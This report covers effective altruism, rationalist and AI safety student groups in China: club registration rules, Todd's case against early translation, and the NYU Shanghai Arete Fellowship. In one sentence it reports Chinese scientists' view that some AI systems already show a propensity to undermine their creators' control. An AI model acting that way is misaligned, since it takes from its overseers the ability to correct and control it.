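# Effective altruism, rationalist and student AI safety groups in China

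## The movements, their groups, and the rules for student clubs in China

Since about 2018, a few small groups have tried to bring effective altruism, rationalist ideas and AI safety to students in mainland China. They have run discussion courses and reading groups on campuses, translated English texts and taught courses in Chinese. *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, a 2018 career guide from 80,000 Hours, lists one group of around 100 Chinese speakers on the messaging app WeChat and local meetups in Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong and Taipei. Most of what outsiders know about the campus groups comes from the organisers' own accounts, which are few and sometimes anonymous. The rules for student clubs are public, and they explain much of what the organisers could and could not attempt.

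### Three overlapping movements

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and act on the most effective ways to help others. It took shape in Oxford around 2010, and many people still know it mainly for donations to charities that work in poor countries. Its priorities have since shifted, and 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that helped to start the movement, now puts global catastrophic risks and emerging technologies, especially AI and pandemics, near the top of its list. 80,000 Hours looks for people who, among other things, want to help everyone equally, wherever they live. Its staff find this attitude rare in foreign policy, where people often start from the national interest.

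The rationalist community is the network around LessWrong, a website that the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members study how people reason badly and how they might reason better, for example by holding each belief only as confidently as the evidence allows. Yudkowsky worried most that a machine much more intelligent than people would escape their control, and the risks of advanced AI became one of the site's main subjects.

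AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Besides research, AI safety includes field-building, which is work to increase the number and skill of people in the field. The Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects* describes typical activities, such as workshops, competitions, social events, fellowships and online resources, which are meant to help existing researchers and make it easier for new ones to start. Student AI safety groups do the same kind of work on much smaller budgets.

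The three movements overlap largely in their people and funding. Rationalists were among the first to write at length about losing control of AI, many effective altruists came to regard it as the most important problem they could work on, and donors from both movements paid for much of the early research. Some local groups serve more than one of these communities. *Effective altruism groups*, an index of posts on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, includes a 2022 notice for a monthly meetup in Halifax, Canada, for rationalists, effective altruists and readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten.

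Many people work on AI safety without belonging to the effective altruism or rationalist movements. This matters in China, where the subject has a following among senior figures, and a student in Beijing can come to it through a professor or an employer without ever hearing of effective altruism. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the rise of the China AI Safety and Development Association as a pivotal moment for the governance of advanced AI in the country.

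### How a campus group works abroad

A new group at an American or British university usually begins with an introductory fellowship, an unpaid course of readings and weekly discussions that lasts about eight weeks. In a typical AI safety version, four to six students meet a facilitator for an hour and a half each week. They first discuss what a general-purpose AI might be able to do and how a system could pick up goals that its developers never intended. Later weeks cover possible remedies, such as training on human feedback or studying the inside of neural networks, and then governance. Each participant finishes with a small project. The format is easy to copy because the readings already exist and the organiser doesn't need to be a researcher.

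The Virginia AI Security Initiative at the University of Virginia, for example, opened its autumn 2026 term with an interest meeting and dinner on 26 August. It took applications until 6 September for two fellowships, one on AI safety and one on AI policy. It also offers research opportunities and connects members with mentors and career opportunities.

Students who finish a fellowship and want more may join a reading group, go on a weekend retreat or discuss their career plans with an organiser. They may then attend conferences. 80,000 Hours considers an Effective Altruism Global conference the best place for someone new to the community to start making connections. Many students visit a stall, fewer complete the fellowship, and a handful change what they plan to do with their lives.

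Much of the support for student groups comes from outside the university. The Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford trains and advises organisers, and by autumn 2022 it was running an accelerator programme for new university groups. The EA Forum index gives a rough history of the funding. The first announcement of grants for community building dates from February 2018. In July 2022 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, announced fellowships for student organisers. A month later the EA Infrastructure Fund announced that it would stop most of its funding for university groups. Organisers therefore depended on a few donors whose policies could change within a term.

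Most groups abroad also register as official clubs, which gets them free rooms, a place at the clubs fair and perhaps a little money. Some universities make registration difficult, and several successful groups have operated without it.

### What a student club needs in mainland China

At least on paper, a student society at a Chinese university may not hold any activities unless it is registered. The national rules are the *高校学生社团建设管理办法* (2020), roughly "Measures for the Development and Management of Student Societies in Higher Education". According to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's local version, the *上海交通大学学生社团建设管理办法* (2020), they came from the Communist Party group in the Ministry of Education and the Central Committee of the Communist Youth League, the Party's organisation for young people. The national rules replaced provisional ones from December 2015.

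To found a club, at least twenty enrolled students with clean disciplinary records must apply together. They need a charter, at least one adviser from the university's current staff, and a supervising unit. The unit should be an office, departmental Party organisation or research institute within the university whose work relates to the club's subject. The application must cover the founders' grades and their *sixiang biaoxian* (思想表现), roughly their political and moral conduct. A review committee working under the Party official in charge of student affairs assesses the application, and the university's Party committee makes the final decision.

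Registration then comes up for review every year. A club that fails has three to six months to fix the problems and may do nothing else during that time. A club whose membership stays below twenty for long cannot renew. That threshold is a serious one for the groups in this report, because two fellowship discussion groups of the usual size would not reach it combined.

The university's Youth League committee handles day-to-day oversight and selects the head of each society, who must have a clear political stance and grades in the top half of the class. In political societies and in volunteering or public-benefit societies, both the head and the adviser must be Party members. An effective altruism society would therefore need a Party member to lead it if it registered as a public-benefit society, but not if it registered as an academic one. The national rules don't specify which category a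 club about the effectiveness of charities or the risks of AI belongs in.

Each activity needs a collective decision by the club, the adviser's consent and the supervising unit's approval. The adviser also checks announcements before they go out, and the Party's student-affairs department vets any website, social media account or publication. Beijing Normal University's *北京师范大学学生社团指导教师管理办法* (2023) also requires advisers to report serious problems to the Youth League committee and the supervising unit. Advisers serve for a year at a time, and their work with the club counts in the university's assessment of their political work and professional ethics.

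The national rules conflict most sharply with the model from abroad over outside ties. They forbid societies that span several universities or regions. A club may not be a branch or member of an outside organisation unless the university agrees, and it may not sign agreements or accept money without approval. In principle, clubs take no outside funding and charge no membership fees, but the university must set aside at least 20 yuan per student per year for club activities. Clubs should also stay away from foreign affairs unless the Party committee makes an exception. A Chinese club could therefore read the same texts as the one in Virginia, but it could not become a chapter of a movement or take a grant from Oxford without approval.

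Individual universities can be stricter. Under Peking University's *北京大学学生社团管理办法* (2019), clubs must register every semester and may not join overseas organisations at all. Tsinghua University's *共青团清华大学委员会学生课外活动申请与审批管理办法* (2020) has a separate approval class for large events, such as gatherings of more than 400 people. The class also covers talks and salons on philosophy or social science, whatever their size, and events with a foreign guest or overseas funding.

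Sino-foreign universities, which a Chinese and a foreign university run jointly, are to follow the national rules "by reference" (参照). This is a looser requirement than the one for ordinary universities, and how much freedom it leaves probably varies by campus. The rules also do not define when a few friends who meet to read together become a society, so the position of such groups is unclear.

Since January 2017, a separate law has required foreign non-governmental organisations to register with the police, or file for temporary activities through a Chinese partner, before working in mainland China.

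### The pressure on Marxist societies in 2018

The best-documented case of a campus club in serious trouble involves students of Marxism, a compulsory subject at Chinese universities. In the summer of 2018, students from Peking University and other elite universities went south to support workers trying to form a trade union at Jasic Technology, a welding equipment maker in Shenzhen. In August, police in riot gear entered the students' lodgings and took away about 40 of them, according to witnesses cited in *Peking University threatens to close down Marxism society* (Yang and Liu, 2018). *Short Cuts*, in the London Review of Books, puts the number of detained activists at 50.

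In September the Peking University Marxist Society could not renew its registration because it had no adviser. By the society's account, teachers in the department of Marxism refused without giving a reason. When a teacher from another department volunteered, the university's Student Society Committee turned the offer down. The department did not respond to Yang and Liu, and the committee declined to comment. The China Project's *The Red Runners of Peking University* reports that Nanjing University also refused to register its Marxist society, and that students who protested there were assaulted.

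The pressure continued after the society lost its registration. SupChina's *Peking University accuses student Marxists of criminal activity* (2018) reports that in November the university's Party committee set up an office for "internal control and management", with inspections and patrols on campus. At the end of December, about a dozen students protested against the university's removal of the society's president, and security staff dragged them away, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China university students protest Marxist group shakeup* (2018). The China Project's *‘Deers’ vs. ‘Horses’* (2019) describes two rival groups by January, one backed by the Party and the other with its WeChat account blocked. The following year's national rules bar a campus from registering a second society of the same or a similar kind, so whichever group holds the registration shuts the other out.

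A reading group on AI risk is very different from the Marxist Society, which had investigated the working conditions of low-paid staff on its own campus and whose members had joined a labour dispute that the police were already treating as a threat. The case is therefore weak evidence about how likely an effective altruism group is to meet the same response. It is better evidence of how a university can act against a club. The university did not have to ban the society, since a club that cannot find an acceptable adviser loses its registration as a matter of routine. An officially approved subject also did not protect the students once their activities had become unwelcome.

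### Timeline, 2018–2026

- 2018: 80,000 Hours publishes its career guidance on China, Todd and Tse (2018), in *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems*.
- August 2018: Police detain students who support the Jasic workers.
- September 2018: The Peking University Marxist Society fails to renew its registration.
- 8 May 2019: Peking University revises its club rules.
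- 23 March 2020: Tsinghua's Youth League committee revises its rules for approving student events.
- First half of 2020: The Ministry of Education's Party group and the Youth League issue the national rules on student societies; Shanghai Jiao Tong University adopts its own version on 12 May.
- August 2022: The EA Infrastructure Fund announces an end to most of its grants to university groups worldwide.
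- November 2022: The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism, collapses; on the EA Forum, a post asks how group leaders should respond.
- July 2025: Concordia AI (安远AI), a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, an event it covers in *Special Edition* (2025).
- 14 July 2026: Concordia AI announces its 2026 report on the state of AI safety in China in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.
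- 21 July 2026: Tsinghua University reports the launch of an AI safety hub (清智人工智能安全枢纽), a centre that gives researchers a place to work, training and visiting positions.

### Four views of how to proceed

People who wanted to spread these ideas in China have disagreed about how. 80,000 Hours favoured a small number of personal connections and advised against building a public movement. Other organisers thought that students needed their own local groups, and some of them ran an introductory fellowship at NYU Shanghai, a Sino-foreign university. A third view is that AI safety is better taught without mentioning effective altruism or rationalism. A fourth is that the teaching should be left to professional organisations such as Concordia AI and universities such as Tsinghua, which have the staff and official standing that a student club lacks.

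## The case for small, personal outreach instead of a public movement

The best-known argument for going slowly in China is Benjamin Todd's *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages*, posted on the EA Forum in March 2018 (Todd, 2018). Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had by then lived in China for almost a year and had helped with the first efforts to promote effective altruism in the West. This experience had made him very cautious about both translating the movement's texts into Chinese and broad outreach there (spreading ideas to a general audience through media, mass translation or open clubs). He proposed starting with personal conversations with a few people who had relevant expertise.

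### Why a bad start might last

The argument depends mostly on what Todd calls "lock in". Articles and websites stay online for years, and people rarely revise a first impression. His example is 80,000 Hours. Many people still thought its main message was earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary, even after the organisation had said many times that this was usually not the best option.

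In Britain and America, lock-in meant years of correcting a misunderstanding, but it could be worse in China, where the government might censor the ideas altogether. In its guide for China specialists, 80,000 Hours adds that the one-party state is often wary of non-governmental groups seeking grassroots change, and that an organisation could hardly recover from being blacklisted. The rest of the case depends heavily on this claim, but 80,000 Hours supports it with general remarks about the political system and gives no example of a similar group being blacklisted.

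Chinese translations can also easily make a bad first impression. The first translation of "effective altruism" was 有效利他主义 (*youxiao lita zhuyi*). According to Todd, its word for altruism implies great self-sacrifice, and the phrase sounds foreign and like a political ideology. The last two characters correspond to "-ism" and also end the Chinese word for Marxism. One candidate translation of "existential risk", the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, was 生存危机, which differs by one character from 生化危机, the Chinese title of the video game series Resident Evil.

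The usual examples also suit Chinese readers poorly. Many English texts discuss donations to charities in Africa, but Chinese donors give much less abroad, and the government bars foreign non-profits from raising money in the country. Todd suggested that a Chinese introduction might quote Mozi, who wrote about universal concern for all people around 400 BC, instead of the philosopher Peter Singer. Its author would need to write excellent Chinese and know effective altruism in depth. Todd thought such people were scarce and that it was better to wait for them. He guessed that translating into French was relatively safe, and he wanted to wait longest for Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic.

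Todd's other two reasons apply in any language. The existing books did not reflect the movement's newer priorities. *Doing Good Better*, William MacAskill's introduction to effective altruism, concentrates on charity and global health. Todd also thought that a few committed people achieve more than a large, casual audience, so he would rather find one dedicated volunteer than fill a lecture hall. As an illustration, someone who puts in ten times the effort of another person and uses it ten times as effectively has a hundred times the impact.

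So Todd recommended a "local movement from scratch", inspired by effective altruism and adapted to the country. Organisers would talk to friends, Chinese speakers already in the movement and the contacts of both, and might then hold small lectures and discussions for promising audiences. Once they had a community of around 100 people, they could write materials and test them within it. They would publish last, preferably through books and podcasts. Todd did not think organisers needed publicity to find their first members, because a survey of the movement had found that personal referral was the most common way people joined.

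Outdated books and casual audiences are reasons to improve outreach, and someone could fix both without waiting. Only the fear of permanent damage justifies delay. Waiting makes sense if a poor launch is likely enough, and its effects lasting enough, to outweigh the good a group could do in the meantime, and if somebody uses the time to prepare a better launch.

### The specialists, the reading lists and the books

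This thinking first led to a new career recommendation. Todd announced on the EA Forum that 80,000 Hours now recommended becoming a China specialist, four days before his post on translation, according to the dates in *China*, the forum's index of posts on the country. The guide he wrote with Brian Tse set a modest target of at least ten people in the movement who had studied the relevant topics or lived in China for three years or more, with perhaps four of them working on AI. To reach it, 80,000 Hours thought more than thirty people might need to try the path seriously, within a wider network of over 100.

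The guide was mainly for people whose advice Western organisations would want, rather than for Chinese students. 80,000 Hours preferred that Chinese citizens who took the path already be significantly involved in the movement in the West. It believed that knowledge about China was in short supply, and that a few strong connections with experts there would do more to address global risks than new members would.

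The reading groups that followed had a similar purpose. In January 2020 Tse and three others compiled *China AI Syllabus* (Ding, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) for people who wanted to study Chinese AI. The China and Global Priorities Group ran a six-week discussion group on AI and China in 2023, and the readings became the basis of *China x AI Reference List* (Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024). The list covers Chinese and international AI governance, the main actors and their views of the risks, and inputs to AI. An update dated August 2025 appeared on the forum that September.

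The compilers describe themselves as non-Chinese volunteers with backgrounds in China studies, and they expected that most readers would not read Chinese easily. They warn that machine translation can miss a word's political significance and that official English versions of government documents sometimes differ from the Chinese. These are good precautions for a foreign analyst, but a student in Wuhan who wanted to discuss AI risk with classmates would get little from the list. The list is also not evidence of outreach to Chinese people on any scale.

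The book translations did reach readers in China. In August 2022 an account called gpcn posted *Working on global priorities and outreach in China* (gpcn, 2022), which builds on the 2018 guide. gpcn reported that more people now had careers related to China and global priorities, and that this had helped support Chinese editions of two books. These were *Human Compatible* (《AI新生》), in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues for building AI systems that remain uncertain about what people want, and *The Precipice* (《危崖》), the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk. gpcn still thought it wise to avoid broad outreach that would lose the detail of the ideas, but said some people were planning more translations and other programmes. Anyone interested could contact them through a form.

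Books suit Todd's approach because they are long enough to explain a complicated idea and tend to attract readers who are already interested. People who knew the subject also helped with some of the Chinese editions. *China-related AI safety and governance*, an 80,000 Hours career review updated in 2026, reports that native Mandarin speakers advised on the Chinese editions of *Human Compatible* and of *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark's book on the future of AI. In 2021 Russell also appeared in a public dialogue with Zhang Hongjiang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, at the academy's conference.

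80,000 Hours has changed its advice on AI more than its advice on outreach. In the first version of its review *China-related AI safety and governance paths* (2022), it suggested that people with strong research credentials could organise workshops and do translations for Chinese AI researchers, but warned that suitable professors and mentors might be hard to find in China. The current version leaves out the workshops and names laboratories to join at universities including Peking, Tsinghua, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. The guide for China specialists still contains its section against outreach, as well as a statement that no Chinese organisation works explicitly on long-term AI safety, which the current review contradicts.

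Some later projects are selective in the way Todd recommended. The Tianxia Forum, an online forum on global priorities and existential risk, asks on its entry form for about twenty hours' prior engagement with the ideas. Applicants must also speak moderate Mandarin or spend at least a fifth of their working time on China. Another organisation, which is anonymous, describes its work on a Manifund fundraising page, *EA Community Building Initiative in China*. It publishes writing adapted to Chinese readers and builds in-person communities from those who take an interest. The organisers say they arrived independently at Todd's vision of a local movement, but they differ from him in publishing first and meeting people afterwards. They report moderate success but give no public details that an outsider could check.

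### Objections to waiting

Readers of Todd's post quickly objected that he had conflated translation with publicity. One commenter pointed out that most of his reasons count against publicity, and that a small group can use a translated text without publicising it. Todd replied that in practice people who translate a text then share it widely. The commenter knew several group leaders who wanted texts in their own language only to read with their members, and doubted that a group could grow to 100 people without such texts. He also questioned the preference for new local texts, arguing that a careful translation is less likely to distort the ideas than asking people around the world to write their own versions.

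A Chinese national living in the West broadly agreed with Todd and thanked him for recognising the cultural difficulties, but thought some translation could be attempted without rushing into a massive effort. This reader suggested that professional translators prepare a small set of core texts, since ideas are hard to retain from conversation alone. However, the reader acknowledged that the first members would probably be students at elite universities and urban professionals, who can read English anyway.

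The same reader doubted that personal outreach was as safe as Todd assumed. As far as the reader knew, the Chinese government closely watches recruitment by foreign social movements. About ten years earlier, missionary friends had told the reader that the police monitored their activities, limited gatherings to fewer than twenty people and sometimes harassed the missionaries. The reader did not know whether this was still true or would apply to effective altruists. This is second-hand evidence about religion, which the state regulates separately, but it raises a risk that Todd says little about. Todd compares the risks of publicity with the benefits of private meetings, without much discussion of how the police might view private meetings with a foreign connection.

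Experience in Europe supported both sides. A commenter from the Effective Altruism Foundation, which had promoted the movement in Germany and Switzerland, strongly agreed with Todd. The foundation had found it hard to correct the belief that effective altruism is only about donations, and German journalists kept returning to Singer's views on infanticide. But an organiser from the Czech Republic reported that his group had succeeded with short messages in the mass media, a few translated articles and conferences. He thought that if the founders had waited longer, they might have lost motivation and done something else. He also said it was hard to build the connections that Todd wanted first, because on his academic salary alone, one conference in Oxford would have cost more than his monthly disposable income.

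Todd replied that the Czech founders already had ties to the movement abroad, and that most of the group could probably read English. He asked whether they might have put off important groups of people. The organiser said yes, adding that it was complicated and he did not want to discuss it publicly. He also agreed that China was extremely difficult and should not be treated as a typical case, so his success with the Czech group is weak evidence of what would happen in China.

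The harshest criticism came later and concerned the effects of Todd's post. In a 2023 EA Forum thread on how to contact effective altruists in China, a commenter wrote that Todd's caution had delayed most translation into Chinese for many years and, apparently sarcastically, called him the community's most influential China expert. That July, a student in Shanghai proposed a national group in *Looking for co-organizers to start an EA awareness group* (2023), and other users downvoted the proposal. One commenter, writing in Chinese, was sad to see this and suggested that Todd's article might be the reason. A donor to the anonymous organisation on Manifund later blamed "a single speculative, outdated and honestly mildly insulting post" for holding back community building in China.

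The funding pattern is consistent with this complaint. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy published *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content*, which offered to pay translators. By November 2023 it had made around 40 grants worth about $950,000, and by March 2024 its total for such projects had reached roughly $1.5 million. The recipients it lists worked in fourteen languages. These include Japanese, Russian and Arabic, but not Chinese, the fourth language for which Todd had advised the longest wait. A later version of the list adds Vietnamese but still omits Chinese. In Hong Kong, where the mainland's rules for student clubs do not apply, the local group was still only looking into Chinese translations in 2023, according to *State of the East and Southeast Asian EAcosystem*.

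None of this proves that one forum post caused the delay. Open Philanthropy may have had no suitable Chinese applicants, or may have left sensitive grants off a list that does not claim to be complete. The critics do not name a translator who gave up because of Todd, and the books came out despite his advice to wait. Still, Todd believes the post had some influence, since people kept asking him about it.

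Todd has also moved closer to his critics' position. In a later comment, he writes that he may have been too negative about smaller countries with similar cultures, and that he should have stressed the importance of expanding into new languages. He had meant that supporters should first build a capable team of native speakers and then invest heavily in it, and he names the Tianxia Fellowship in China as a good example. He describes himself as more in favour of expansion than in 2018, including mass outreach in general.

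Another objection is that waiting won't stop people in China from forming a first impression, because others will spread the ideas anyway. This is largely right for AI risk. 80,000 Hours cites the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who observed that Chinese readers quickly get translations of Western reporting on AI. In April 2025, a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly surpasses people. By the end of the month, Chinese-language media had covered it widely enough for someone to post an analysis of the coverage on the forum. The ideas also had local supporters. Singer and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), trace Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. Invitations to international events such as the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain then drew in senior figures.

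Todd could fairly reply that this history supports him, since AI safety entered China through a few experts rather than a public campaign. But it also weakens the reason for leaving texts untranslated. If newspapers and bloggers will describe the ideas anyway, readers need a reliable Chinese version to check those descriptions against. The objection is weaker for effective altruism as a whole, which has no comparable group of Chinese scientists supporting it.

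### Has waiting preserved an opportunity?

The strategy worked only if an early public launch was likely to do lasting damage and the opportunity it would have ruined still exists. The European cases provide only partial evidence about the first condition. In Germany, a misleading first impression lasted for years, as Todd predicted, but the movement survived it, and another commenter in the 2018 discussion still called Germany the most successful case of translation. The reason for special caution in China was that the government might blacklist the movement, which was not a risk in Germany or the Czech Republic. One participant suggested trying a bolder approach in Taiwan first, which would have tested the Chinese vocabulary and examples but not the reaction of the authorities in Beijing.

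On the second condition, China is clearly still open to discussion of AI risk. 80,000 Hours cites a 2025 national AI governance framework that acknowledges the possible loss of human control, and a meeting in Shanghai that year where leading Chinese scientists agreed that some AI systems already show a capability and propensity to undermine their creators' control. A clumsy campaign by effective altruists in 2018 might have made the subject suspect, but it is at least as likely that the scientists would have carried on regardless, and there is no evidence on record to settle which.

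The evidence is even thinner for effective altruism. No source in this debate reports that the government has blacklisted the movement, but this would be expected whether caution had protected the groups or they were too small to attract attention. Stronger evidence would be a public launch by a well-prepared Chinese team that went better than the early attempts elsewhere. The anonymous organisation may be trying something like this, but it publishes too little for outsiders to judge.

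It is also unclear when the waiting was supposed to end. Todd's plan allowed written materials at around 100 people, and the WeChat group in the 2018 guide already had about that many members. Joining a chat group takes much less understanding than he had in mind, so he could reasonably say the threshold had not been met. His later standard, a capable team of native speakers, is more sensible but no easier to measure, and a cautious funder can always decide that the team is not ready.

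## The case for founding local groups, and the organisers who tried

A few people in China began organising while advisers and funders abroad were still debating when the country would be ready. In September 2022 a student started a discussion course at NYU Shanghai. Others later proposed a national group and clubs in international high schools, and an anonymous organisation tried to build a community from the readers of its Chinese articles. Nearly everything known about these attempts comes from the people who made them.

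### Why the organisers did not want to wait

The organisers' first argument is China's importance. The Shanghai student who called for a national group in 2023 pointed to China's role in AI risk and carbon emissions, and believed that many citizens and teachers would support the cause. A year later, the founder of the NYU Shanghai fellowship made a more detailed case in a retrospective on the EA Forum. Only about 10 per cent of Chinese eggs came from cage-free farms in 2019, so animal welfare campaigners still had much to do. Established philanthropists, many of them from the property business, tend to give to local causes, but younger donors who made their money in technology often support a wider range.

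The founder did not expect China to compete in developing transformative AI (AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did) for at least three years. But Chinese companies were quick to adopt and improve Western technology, and by mid-2024 they had six of the top twenty language models ranked by Elo score, which is based on head-to-head comparisons.

The organisers and Todd agree on all of this. 80,000 Hours wanted more China specialists precisely because it thought the country mattered so much. They disagree about who should do the work, and when. The founder argued that a community based in China can do much more than an international one, and gave the example of plant-based food. International organisations had worked on introducing it, but it still had a long way to go in adoption and public perception. The argument is plausible for any work that depends on knowing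 Chinese institutions and staying in touch with them for years. However, it favours long-term residents, and hardly applies to foreign students who will leave before long.

The organisers also believed that capable students would take an interest if somebody asked them. The founder reported that several people had asked for advice about starting fellowships in China. Some of the fellowship's participants wanted to keep it going after the founder left. This shows some interest, at least among students who read English comfortably and had chosen an international education. It is much weaker evidence of interest among students at ordinary Chinese universities, where nobody has published the results of a similar course.

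### The Arete Fellowship at NYU Shanghai

NYU Shanghai is one of New York University's three main campuses, along with New York and Abu Dhabi. The founder had long wanted to study in China and arrived with about a year and a half of experience with effective altruism, including an introductory fellowship and an EA Global conference. Fellowships had already succeeded at the other two campuses, so Shanghai seemed a promising place for a third.

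The founder asked for advice, received a lot of criticism, and chose names, meeting places and email wording carefully. The course became the Arete Fellowship, after the Greek word for excellence, and its advertising avoided the vocabulary of effective altruism, partly because of conditions in China and partly to attract more people.

The course followed the eight-week format of introductory fellowships abroad, with some videos as well as readings. The founder gave research and quantitative methods slightly more weight than usual, because NYU students seemed to ask more questions and want more theory. The course was meant to teach students to think as effective altruists do and to apply this to their careers. Students who finished could call themselves NYU Shanghai Arete Fellows and received invitations to other projects and networks in the movement.

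The fellowship ran for two consecutive semesters, and the founder published results for the second. Nine of the twelve participants completed it, which the founder defined as attending every meeting. The average satisfaction score was 9.6 out of 10. Eleven said they would definitely recommend the course and the twelfth said maybe. About three later attended EA Global conferences, about three decided to become vegetarian, and about four took a pledge with Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to promise to give a tenth of their income to effective charities. One was strongly considering a career in AI safety.

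These are good results for a small course, but they come from a weak survey. The founder sent it after the school year had ended and warned that some of the figures might be limited because few people responded. That seems inconsistent with the recommendation figure, which covers all twelve participants. Perhaps everyone answered some questions and only a few answered the rest, or the founder collected part of the data another way. If only a few people replied, they were probably the ones who had enjoyed the course most, and the average of 9.6 would be little evidence of what the others thought.

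The figures for behaviour deserve more weight than the satisfaction score, since going to a conference takes more effort than ticking a box, but most of them are the founder's approximations. The pledge count combines full pledges to give a tenth of one's income with trial pledges, which require much less. Nobody has published a follow-up on whether participants kept their pledges or their new diets. There was no comparison group, and people who sign up for eight weeks of reading about social impact might have attended a conference or made a pledge anyway. The survey supports the conclusion that a student could run this course in Shanghai and that several participants took it seriously, but it can't show how much the course changed them.

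The written answers are more mixed than the scores. One participant now wanted "an effective career as well as a lucrative one", and another had become more aware of what charities do with donations. Asked what they would change, participants suggested shorter and more varied readings, better organisation and more material on AI. One wanted articles from outside effective altruism each week, because the movement's own writing was full of jargon and sometimes hard to follow. The founder had removed the jargon from the advertising, but the readings still contained it.

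The new vegetarians had the more practical problem of finding food. The founder wrote that purely vegetarian food is scarce in Shanghai, and that even dishes restaurants label as vegetarian often contain a little meat. The founder, who was becoming vegan, often had to cook at home, which many busy students could not do. Vegan restaurants cost much more than ordinary ones, which made it awkward to share the meals out that student groups elsewhere rely on to help classmates become friends.

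### How the fellowship ended

The Arete Fellowship stopped because it could not get official approval on terms its founder would accept, and because the founder left without a successor. No one appears to have banned it.

The difficulties with approval began at the university's Student Organizations Committee. According to the founder, all its members were Chinese nationals who had experience only of institutions in China, and it controlled clubs much more tightly than NYU did in New York. It often communicated with Chinese students in Chinese, which could make foreign students feel excluded. The founder had a friendly meeting with the head of the committee about setting up an effective altruism group, but the proposed group's strong connections to the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford raised concerns about foreign influence.

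The founder thought a lack of diverse viewpoints on the committee might have contributed to the problem. The committee has not given its side. The national rules on clubs' outside ties may be a simpler explanation, since a committee with very different members would probably have asked about Oxford too because of them.

The administration strongly encouraged the group to meet off campus or work with professors instead, and pressed it to merge with an existing club. The founder rejected merging with a club such as the philosophy or environmental club, fearing that this would compromise effective altruism's distinct mission and values. The fear was reasonable, because effective altruists want to compare causes before choosing one, and an environmental club has already chosen.

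Even so, merging with an existing club might have been worth the compromise, since without a merger no group was formed. The final cohort was too small to found its own club under the national rules, and an existing club would already have been registered. A philosophy club could have offered an eight-week course on how to do good without adopting the rest of the movement's programme.

NYU's study-away programme made it harder to keep organisers. Students can spend two semesters at the university's other locations, and organisers were often among those who left. The group lost momentum each time. The effective altruism groups at different campuses had no shared organisation that could plan for these absences or find replacements.

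Some fellows still wanted to take over. The founder advised them to reconsider, fearing they might explain the ideas in ways others would misinterpret. Elsewhere this would have mattered less, since new organisers can learn from their mistakes, but the founder thought people in China had to be cautious even in academic settings. The founder recommended that the fellows develop their skills through other effective altruism programmes instead, and the group paused indefinitely.

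This last decision probably mattered as much as the committee's. The fellowship had run for two semesters despite the constraints, and the founder wrote that it would have continued if the founder had stayed. The obstacle was serious, but the group also lacked anyone else the founder trusted to deal with it. By then the founder had come close to Todd's position that a few well-prepared people should go first. That standard is especially hard to meet at a university where organisers leave after a year or two, because fellows can only become good organisers by organising.

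The founder may still have been right about the risk. The fellows would have borne the consequences of a mistake, and those who were Chinese citizens could not have escaped those consequences by moving to New York, as the founder later did. After a year away from community building, the founder planned to resume it in New York and offered advice to anyone who wanted to try again in China.

### A national group and a plan for high schools

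The student who proposed a national group in July 2023 had followed effective altruism for two years and believed there were no groups in China, although the Arete Fellowship had been running in the same city until that spring. In *Question about contacting EAs in China*, a forum thread from February 2023, someone who had looked online for active chapters also reported finding none in the country. One reply said that it was best to reach people there through connections. The fellowship's founder made a website for it, but its advertising avoided the movement's name, which made it hard for the movement's supporters to find.

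The proposed group would first recruit members and spread awareness, then offer introductory courses in Chinese and translate important texts. The student spoke both languages and wanted a co-organiser with more knowledge of effective altruism and better contacts. Together they would set up a website, decide how to structure the group and connect it to the movement abroad. The student knew one or two effective altruists in China, but they did not seem very available.

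This was almost exactly the broad outreach that Todd had warned against. Downvotes left the post with one point in *China*, but the replies were kinder. One person offered to send some thoughts privately. Another recommended keeping the group as independent of the global organisation as possible and giving it plenty of "Chinese characteristics". This reader guessed that the authorities might even welcome utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being, provided nobody associated it with Western politics. The advice about independence fits what happened at NYU Shanghai, where the connection to Oxford was the main worry.

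The student had said little about political risk or the rules for clubs. The ban on societies that span several universities would have forced the group off campus or into a loose network of friends. In the comments below the post, someone who appears to be the student wrote in Chinese that Confucian culture still limited how people thought, and that most looked after their own families and rarely considered donating to charity or helping others effectively. That is hard to reconcile with the hope that many citizens would want to invest in the cause. There is no public record of the group launching.

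Two and a half weeks after the founder's retrospective, another forum post proposed clubs in China's international high schools, where most students go on to universities abroad. The writers, at least one of whom attended such a school, had rejected university clubs because the government scrutinised those more heavily.

They had noticed that applicants to American universities need evidence of leadership and community service, and that families will pay a great deal for it. They estimated that 80 per cent of affluent international students hire a private admissions counsellor, at a cost of more than a million yuan over their time at school. Many students choose activities that look good on an application but do little to help anyone, such as a few days' teaching in a village. Effective altruism clubs would offer the same leadership roles and useful contacts while directing the students'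 efforts and money to better causes.

To support the plan, the authors estimated how much the clubs could raise. About 350,000 Chinese students went abroad to study in 2020, and the authors assumed that 100,000 of them came from international schools. If each student's parents gave 100 yuan, or about $14, the clubs would raise $1.4 million a year, which the authors thought could save 250 lives. Including all three years of high school would increase the total to around $4 million. These estimates require every family at every school to donate. If one family in a hundred did, the clubs would raise $14,000 a year instead of $1.4 million. The authors also wanted the money to go to charities affiliated with effective altruism, which the ban on fundraising by foreign non-profits would make difficult.

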